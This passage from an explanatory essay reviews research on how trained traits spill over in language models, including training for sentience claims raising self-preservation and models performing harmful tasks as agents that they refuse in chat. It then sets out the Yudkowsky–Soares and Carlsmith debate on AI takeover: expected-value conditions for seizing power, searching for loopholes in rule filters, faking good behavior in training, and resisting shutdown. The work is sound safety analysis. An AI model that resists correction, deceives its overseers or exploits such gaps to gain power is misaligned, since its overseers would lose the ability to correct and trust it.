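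Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of the 240 main runs because the treatment did not strengthen the intended trait enough. In the remaining runs, the average effect on other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the intended trait.

To test whether models follow human psychology, Hunter and colleagues matched the traits to ones that psychologists measure in people. For example, people who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 such correlations for 27 of the 276 possible pairs of traits. Claude used them to place every trait on six broad dimensions and calculated a forecast for each pair. The table compares this forecast with other forecasts of the spillover from fine-tuning. Each forecast's score is its rank correlation ρ with the measured effects, which is 1 if the forecast puts the effects in exactly the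 right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Basis of the forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without a set theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning for no particular trait | 0.34 |
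| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| Reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Human psychology helped somewhat in predicting how models would extend trained traits, especially for the pairs most strongly correlated in people, where ρ rose to 0.41. Other models were a much better guide. The same was true of image classifiers, whose mistakes resembled one another's far more than they resembled people's. A developer can use that regularity without knowing why it holds, but she has to carry out the same training on another model first, or use the easier but less accurate method of instructing her own model to show the trait.

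### Why human traits forecast so little

The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits forecast spillover much better than human psychology did, even though that average ignores the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues call this common shift "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, almost any fine-tuning made the model claim sentience more, care less about the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across the 24 traits, the shift closely followed the difference between the finished model and its pre-trained version (ρ = 0.88). This supports the idea that fine-tuning wears away earlier training, whichever trait it targets. Human character gives no basis for predicting drift, because people don't have a pre-trained version to return to.

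Predictions based on how traits go together in people failed most clearly for cooperation. Cooperative people tend to be kind, so training for cooperation should have made the models more agreeable and less willing to do harm. Instead, averaged over the three models, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. In hindsight, a general tendency to go along with requests could explain the increased compliance, but not why the models also became harsher. Drift may explain part of the result, since fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B for other traits also raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99.

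Other effects ran in only one direction. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as forecast, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08, not the forecast 0.60. Strengthening spitefulness made the models more power-seeking and more willing to help with harm, but strengthening narcissism or power-seeking hardly affected spitefulness.

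One-way effects do not necessarily make a model unlike a person. The human correlations show which traits occur together across different people, whereas the experiments changed a trait in one model. Honest people may be less narcissistic on average, but training that made someone more narcissistic might not make him less honest. To find out whether the models changed as people would, researchers would need to know how training for one trait affects the others in people. The 0.32 therefore measures how well human personality statistics forecast a model's behavior, and is only indirect evidence about whether the model generalizes like a person.

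People might also foresee effects that cannot be predicted from correlations between human traits. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest spillover from a harmless trait to a worrying one. Personality research has no correlation for this pair, since people do not differ in whether they are sentient. Yet a person might well guess that a character who claims to have feelings would also want to go on existing. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude and the models themselves for forecasts, but no people, so their study does not show how well people would have predicted these effects.

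The comparison with other models also has a weakness. All three models learned from the same example answers, which Hunter and colleagues acknowledge always conveyed more than one trait. If the answers written to show cooperation also sounded stern, all three models could have learned to sound stern. That would raise the agreement between models and lower their agreement with human psychology, without revealing much about how models generalize. Drift shared by the models could also raise the agreement between them.

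However, a statistical analysis sorted most of the traits into three groups that were nearly the same in every model. One combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and flattery. Another had care and agreeableness at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is right in direction but far from complete. It does not explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had such different side effects. A defender could reply that 50 written answers reveal more about their author than a reward does, though nobody has tested this.

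The study covers only three models, two of them versions of the same one, and larger models may behave differently. Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, so some of the individual effects may be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.71 and 0.32, because random variation in the results would weaken every forecast. One AI judge did all the scoring. A second AI judge agreed closely with it on 1,200 answers (ρ = 0.92), but people only spot-checked the scores, so a bias shared by both judges could have gone unnoticed.

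### Forecasting from inside the model

Developers may be able to forecast the side effects of training by examining a model's internal activity, without training anything. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four pre-trained models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. They used two kinds of training, one with example answers and the other with pairs of answers in which one followed the value better.

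They tested the models on scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's average score for a value is a before training on another value and a′ afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

For one of the forecasts, Liu and colleagues had each model process answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, and recorded the average difference in internal activity. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two produced similar differences. The best forecasts based on internal activity correlated with the real effects at ρ = 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05, so training on one value may have little effect on another with a similar description.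 A program compared the descriptions, though, and people might do better by thinking about how each value works in practice. Comparing examples of behavior instead of descriptions improved the forecasts substantially, even without access to the model's internals.

Forecasts of this kind require only that the model's internal activity be informative, not that the model be humanlike. The patterns of similarity between values were also much the same across models, with an average ρ of 0.84, so the pattern measured in one model might be useful for another.

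The internal measure also helped predict how firmly a model would keep to its training. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated those values, as if the model had given it, and checked whether the model went back to following them. Models trained on values with similar internal patterns recovered more often (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions had no clear relationship with recovery.

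Both the 0.45 and the 0.43 leave most of the variation unexplained. They can help a developer decide which combinations of values to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

### What models say and what agents do

All of these studies judged models by the text they produced in conversations or short scenarios. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about what it would do in a described situation are poor evidence of how it will act as an agent, with tools, a memory and a long task to complete. Some of the trait and value tests come close to asking this kind of question.

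They compare two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads that an email has announced its replacement, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must choose whether to do so. An agent in a real office would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about rival companies and a cheerful email that mentions an upgrade. Nothing would indicate that the email mattered, list the options or mark one of them as a moral choice.

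Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe three other differences besides what the model receives. An agent can combine many small actions that are each harmless alone. It also reacts to the results of its actions, so its behavior can change over a long task. And the software around the model prompts it to plan, remember and reason in ways that a single question does not.

Psychologists face the same problem with people, and they deal with it by checking questionnaires against behavior. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also act like extraverts. Researchers have checked few tests of language models this way. If a model's answers and actions differ more than a person's do, that gap would be a failure to generalize as people do, and the study of 24 traits could not have detected it.

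The most relevant evidence compares the same model in conversation and as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For instance, they report that access to tools greatly improves a model's accuracy, which shows that agents can do more but not that their tendencies differ. Models' answers could also understate how often they misbehave as agents and still rank the models in the right order. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard the question as open.

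Researchers could test the link directly by giving tools to the models trained for cooperation and checking whether they carry out harmful tasks more often, as well as agree to them more often. Testing one set of tools would not be enough, because other companies can build a released model into agents that its developer never tested.

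## Must a safe system's motives be humanlike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect machines powerful enough to kill everyone to make the same kind of mistake as the agent that ran past the coin. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI systems will pursue strange goals that nobody intended, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would destroy humanity in the process. Their central claim covers any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, also expect a catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

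### Drives that happened to fit the training

Developers don't write a modern AI's behavior line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and warn in their book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* that they violate many assumptions people make about machines. In an earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares explained that this worries him because he expects AIs to care about things that happened to accompany reward during training, "in weird and specific ways", instead of what their trainers intended.

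His example is the human appetite. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave people tastes for certain foods rather than a desire for whatever food would best help them do the same. Some of these tastes are oddly specific, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Someone watching early humans, long before ice cream existed, would have had little chance of predicting that.

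Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), sets out the book's argument in four steps:

1. Current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behavior.
2. The world that would best satisfy those drives is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and reshape it to satisfy them.
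4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, it will create a world that is almost worthless to people.

The argument doesn't require an AI to hate anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when AIs don't care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends. Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky and Soares to use "wanting" to mean roughly a stubborn tendency to steer events toward some outcome, which a machine might have without feeling anything.

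Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many drives, at least one of them open-ended, so that a little more matter or energy would always satisfy it a little better. They also think that good behavior in training is poor evidence of how the AI will behave later. Their concern is a much higher-stakes form of goal misgeneralization. People, for example, evolved to want sex, which used to lead to children, and then they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would meet unfamiliar situations all the time because its intelligence would give it so many new options.

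Critics have questioned the comparison with evolution. Natural selection never tested how people would behave once they had contraceptives, whereas a dog breeder watches the animals and chooses again in each generation. AI developers can do more than breeders, because they can specify the desired response to billions of inputs and withhold reward from behavior they dislike. But breeders start with an animal whose basic character is already known, and can change it only a little at a time. Developers have no such starting point, and they often use reward programs that are themselves trained and can't say exactly what those programs reward.

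### An AI to rule or an AI to obey

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks current methods may well produce alien motives, but he denies that this makes disaster nearly certain. He calls motives "humanlike" if they are built from human concepts, whether or not any person has those motives. An AI that cared only about making paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have humanlike motives in this sense and could still cause a catastrophe.

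Carlsmith also sees some reasons to doubt that AI motives will be very alien. Evolution could not make early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. But language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers train them to behave well, so those concepts can become motives. The models' good behavior has also carried over to new situations fairly well. He complains that pessimists count episodes like the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote, the misbehavior he knew of mostly served aims that people could recognize, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal.

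The rest of Carlsmith's reply assumes that the motives are alien anyway. It depends on Yudkowsky's distinction between sovereign and corrigible AI. A sovereign AI has values so exactly right that people could let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it, while a corrigible AI has imperfect values but accepts correction or shutdown. A small flaw in a sovereign AI's values could be disastrous. If it valued everything people value except variety, it might fill the galaxies with copies of a single happy moment. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI would need exactly the right values, and that current methods can't achieve this.

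But Carlsmith doesn't think developers should try to build a sovereign AI. Even a perfectly benevolent sovereign would probably take over the world, since it could arrange a better future than quarreling humans would. He wants AIs that follow instructions and don't take over. As he understands Yudkowsky and Soares, they agree that a corrigible AI is the better goal for now, but they expect attempts to build one to fail.

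Whether an AI would try to seize power depends, in Carlsmith's account, on four features of its motives:

- ambition, or how much it wants what power would bring;
- satisfaction, or how content it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue;
- inhibition, or how averse it is to the means of seizing power;
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

Suppose that power is worth 10 to an AI, a failed attempt costs it 20, its aversion to the means costs it 3 either way, and its best permitted option is worth 2. If p is its chance of success, it will try to seize power only when

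10p − 20(1 − p) − 3 > 2

so p must be above about 83%. If its aversion to the means were 10 instead of 3, it would not try even if it were certain to succeed. One open-ended drive among many is therefore not enough to make an AI rebel. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares get their conclusion by assuming that takeover would be practically free, so that the slightest ambition would decide the matter. That might be true for a superintelligence. He is more concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research and for which a takeover attempt would be risky.

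Some researchers propose making AIs averse to risk, whatever else they want. Suppose an AI values x dollars' worth of resources at 1 − e^(−x/100). A guaranteed $500 is then worth 0.993 to it, and all the wealth in the universe is worth at most 1. It would give up the $500 to attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99.3% sure of success. Such an AI could have a very strange goal and still be safe to employ, as long as it trusted that it would be paid. If it thought it had only a 50% chance of receiving the $500, it would prefer a takeover attempt with a 60% chance of success.

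### Cats and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith compares an AI choosing a picture that contains a cat, from a set of pictures, with an AI choosing an action that fits a commonsense reading of its instructions, from a set of possible actions. Image classifiers don't recognize cats the way people do, and imperceptible changes to a picture can fool them, but he considers them reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike their training data. If the training data are accurate and the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, he sees no clear reason why choosing the action should be much harder.

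He also imagines two AIs that are both honest throughout training. One is guided by the human concept of honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. If the first AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be just as safe, provided that schmonesty also rules out the lies that matter for safety. People's concepts of honesty differ too. Bob and Sally might disagree about far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an unusual situation has no particular reason to expect Bob to lie in it.

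How reassuring this is depends on where the two concepts differ. An AI whose concept counted novels as lies would refuse to write fiction, which would be a nuisance. An AI whose concept permitted any falsehood that nobody could check would look equally honest in training if its developers checked everything, but it would start to lie once it knew things they couldn't verify. Bob and Sally probably don't differ in such a dangerous way, because they belong to the same species and learned about honesty from other people. Carlsmith calls it a quantitative question whether the differences that people tolerate in one another are as large as those between people and AIs.

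Image classifiers do well under many distribution shifts, but some networks that reliably detected breast cancer at familiar hospitals did no better than guessing at a new one. A failure rate that is acceptable for classifying photographs could also be disastrous elsewhere. If one in 10,000 of an AI's decisions goes badly wrong, a million decisions will produce 100 disasters. Carlsmith agrees that AIs able to destroy the world would have to be far more reliable than image classifiers.

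Carlsmith's standard applies only to the dangerous situations that an AI actually encounters. In those, it must either follow its instructions or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic. An AI that started answering everything in rhyme would be malfunctioning, but it would still meet the standard. So an AI could be safe without always judging as a person would. Carlsmith's main criticism of the book is that it shows only that an AI's behavior will go wrong somewhere. To reach its conclusion, the book would have to show that the AI will go wrong in situations it actually encounters, and that it will do so by seizing power.

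### Filtering options and searching through them

An AI can use a concept as a filter, to rule options out, or it can try to maximize the concept. Carlsmith suspects that a filter can tolerate more error in the concept. Recognizing an unfamiliar cat takes a less exact concept of "cat" than producing the most catlike image possible, because a search for the extreme can find images that fit the concept but aren't catlike. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing she could say. A corrigible AI could reject ways of seizing power in the same way.

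The other reasons matter, though. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the options that an AI's filter lets through is harmful. If the AI picks at random from the options that passed, the risk of harm is 0.1%. Now suppose its task is to make money. It looks through 10,000 options that passed the filter, about 10 of them harmful, and picks the most profitable.

If harm has nothing to do with profit, any option is equally likely to be the most profitable, and the risk is still 0.1%. But if every harmful option is more profitable than every harmless one, the AI will choose a harmful option whenever it finds one. With n options, the risk is then

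1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Options searched | Risk if harm and profit are unrelated | Risk if harmful options always pay more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.9% |

Most real cases would be somewhere in between. If each harmful option were 100 times as likely as each harmless one to be the most profitable, the risk would be about 9%, even with 10,000 options.

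A filter is therefore much safer than maximization only if its mistakes are unrelated to what the AI is looking for. Some probably would be related, because deception, lawbreaking and control over other people can all be profitable. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that flaws in a concept are a serious problem when the concept has to restrain a separate drive toward some outcome.

He is more hopeful about a broad concept such as following instructions. If an AI makes money only because its instructions tell it to, a flaw in its understanding of instructions might also weaken its pursuit of money, making it less useful instead of more dangerous. But this depends on the flaw affecting both parts of the instructions, and an AI could understand "make money" perfectly while misunderstanding "but stay within the law".

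Carlsmith also argues that maximizing a slightly wrong concept need not be dangerous if the concept applies to actions. The most "schmonest" action available might be bizarre, but there is no general reason for it to involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are different, because more power would help an AI achieve almost any of them.

### Finding a way around the rules

A capable agent could make matters worse by looking for gaps in its filter. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. A list of forbidden actions would always be missing something, so if developers stop an AI from lying, it may find a way to seize power without lying, and if they block that too, it may find another.

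Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, but points out that it isn't specific to alien motives. If there were enough easy routes to power, even an AI with impeccable human scruples could find one that its scruples allowed. The objection therefore applies to any attempt to restrain a very capable agent with rules, and making the rules more humanlike would not answer it.

He proposes several defenses. Developers can limit what an AI is able to do, and give many AIs only short tasks, where long-term power would be of little use. They can forbid the most dangerous kinds of behavior by name, since many of these are easy to identify in advance. They might also be able to tell an AI to behave "corrigibly" in general, and have other AIs look for loopholes in its instructions.

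Limiting the AI to 100 options would cut the worst-case risk from near certainty to 10%. For a search through 10,000 options, adding a second filter that caught 99% of the harmful options missed by the first would also cut the risk to 10%. But the second filter would add nothing if both filters missed the same options, and it would help little if the AI could work out what both would miss.

The rules also need the right weight. An AI that is only mildly averse to lying will lie when enough is at stake. One that treats lying as absolutely forbidden may become obsessed with avoiding any chance of it and refuse, for example, to say that it will probably rain tomorrow. Carlsmith favors a large but finite weight, and accepts that finding it will be difficult.

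The rules Carlsmith has in mind apply to the action at hand, not to its long-term results. An AI with such a rule against lying would not tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. Likewise, an AI with a rule to follow instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow none afterwards. Some researchers argue that an agent like this is inconsistent over time, that others could exploit it, and that a very capable AI would therefore not stay that way. Carlsmith replies that its preferences can be perfectly consistent at any one moment, and that the harm from being exploitable may be too small to matter.

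One further objection from readers of Carlsmith's essay was that it is a mistake to think about very capable AIs in terms of how their behavior generalizes, because they will plan. An AI that cared only about reward would behave well for as long as it couldn't escape human control, and its good behavior would reveal nothing about what it would do once it could escape. The comparison with cat classifiers does not cover such a case because, as Carlsmith agrees, an image classifier has no plan to mislead anyone. He treats deliberate deception as a separate problem that developers have to solve first.

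Another objection was that people follow rules largely because they want to approve of themselves, whereas training will mostly teach an AI to achieve results and add the rules as an outer layer. The AI might then treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its task. The suggested alternative was to make keeping people in control the AI's main goal, so that its planning would support obedience instead of working against it. But the AI's concept of "keeping people in control" could be slightly wrong, and the AI would then pursue that mistaken concept as its main goal.

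### From safe tests to dangerous choices

Developers can't safely find out whether an AI would seize power by giving it the chance. Carlsmith therefore divides the work into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking its good behavior there.
3. Study how its behavior carries over from one safe situation to another, until there is good reason to expect that it will also follow instructions in the dangerous situations it will face.
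4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue in those situations.

Alien motives cause trouble in the second and third steps. Carlsmith concedes that they make behavior harder to predict, because people can't use their own understanding of a concept to predict how the AI will apply it. With schmonesty, developers could base their predictions only on the AI's past behavior.

How well that record predicts dangerous behavior depends on how different the dangerous situations are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be enormously different, because the AI will have become much more intelligent in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid increasing an AI's capability and its freedom at the same time. They could make it more capable only while it had no chance of seizing power, then test it at its new level before giving it more freedom.

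Developers could also keep training an AI on a random sample of its real tasks. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks the developers would check, the unchecked ones would be no different from its training data. This requires someone to judge the work correctly, which becomes harder as the work exceeds what people can do. Carlsmith hopes other AIs can help judge it.

Even so, he lists several ways the step into dangerous situations could fail. A better chance of gaining power could make it more tempting. The AI's refusals could turn out to be shallow once it has new options, or new knowledge could disrupt the concepts its rules depend on. There may also be causes nobody has thought of. The plan would be especially fragile if developers switched to a new kind of AI in a hurry, since what they had learned about the old kind might not apply.

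### Building in human social drives

Some researchers want to start from the drives that make people kind. One such proposal concerns a possible future AI that learns much as the human brain does. The AI's developers would have to write a reward function, the program that determines what the AI finds rewarding. In people, innate drives determine what is rewarding, and they sometimes produce compassionate and trustworthy adults.

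The proposal uses two of these drives. The first is sympathy, which would make the AI find it rewarding when people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because the most efficient way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and drug them. The second is a drive for approval, which rewards a person when others think well of her. In people, it develops into pride in being honest or helpful, and into respect for social norms and other people's wishes. The AI would need both drives, but it would not need spite or pleasure in an enemy's pain.

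An AI that wanted approval might brainwash people into admiring it. The proposal's answer is that people also seek the approval of figures who can't give it. Someone may try to act in a way that a cartoon character would respect, for example, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed. If an AI's pride worked like this, it would not depend on what real people thought. But it is unclear whether such pride would last. People who can no longer be caught or criticized sometimes stop behaving well, and a superintelligence would be in that position permanently.

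Other parts of the proposal are also unsolved. Nobody knows how to link the reward function to the concepts of human feelings that the AI would learn for itself. The AI might also not extend its sympathy to the right beings. People sympathize with their families and not with bacteria, and they disagree about flies. An AI could become indifferent to people or devoted to the welfare of teddy bears. Balancing the drives is another problem, since too much sympathy leads back to the drugged population and too little has no effect. The proposal's author expects it to fail but prefers it to the other plans he has considered.

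This approach requires a selection of humanlike drives, not motives identical to any person's. Those drives would not guarantee humanlike behavior, because an AI would lack the conditions in which people's drives develop: a human body, a human childhood, and the company of others with roughly equal power.

For some purposes, human motives would be a handicap. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or having their values changed by force. A corrigible AI would have to accept the nearest equivalents, shutdown and retraining, so in this respect it should be less like a person. It could still refuse to take part in something abhorrent, as a conscientious objector would, but it would not resist if people then retrained it.

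### Different mechanisms, same verdicts

Much of this disagreement is about what has to be humanlike. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people show an anthropocentric bias when they deny that a system has a competence merely because its mechanism differs from the human one. For example, if an AI reliably distinguishes lies from honest mistakes, the fact that it does so in an unfamiliar way is no reason to say that it can't really distinguish them. The relevant standard is whether it gives the right verdicts across the cases that the competence covers.

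Carlsmith takes a similar view of motives. He points out that human behavior also comes from a tangle of circuits, and thinks that what matters is how the whole system behaves. But a competence is only what a system can do, and an AI could recognize every lie and still tell lies. Avoiding anthropocentric bias therefore removes a bad argument that alien systems are unsafe, but provides no evidence that they are safe.

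It is also not a bias to be less certain about an alien system in an untested situation. A different mechanism is a reason to expect that an AI may behave differently from a person in some situations, but not a reason to dismiss what the AI has already shown it can do. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks knowing that an AI works as people do would be one source of confidence in its behavior, and that developers might get enough confidence from other sources, such as extensive testing.

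He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down chances of gaining power when they are smarter than people and have strange, poorly understood drives. He thinks this approach might work for earlier generations of AI. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, he wants those AIs to help researchers find a way to give it more humanlike motives, or to replace current methods with ones that people can control more precisely.
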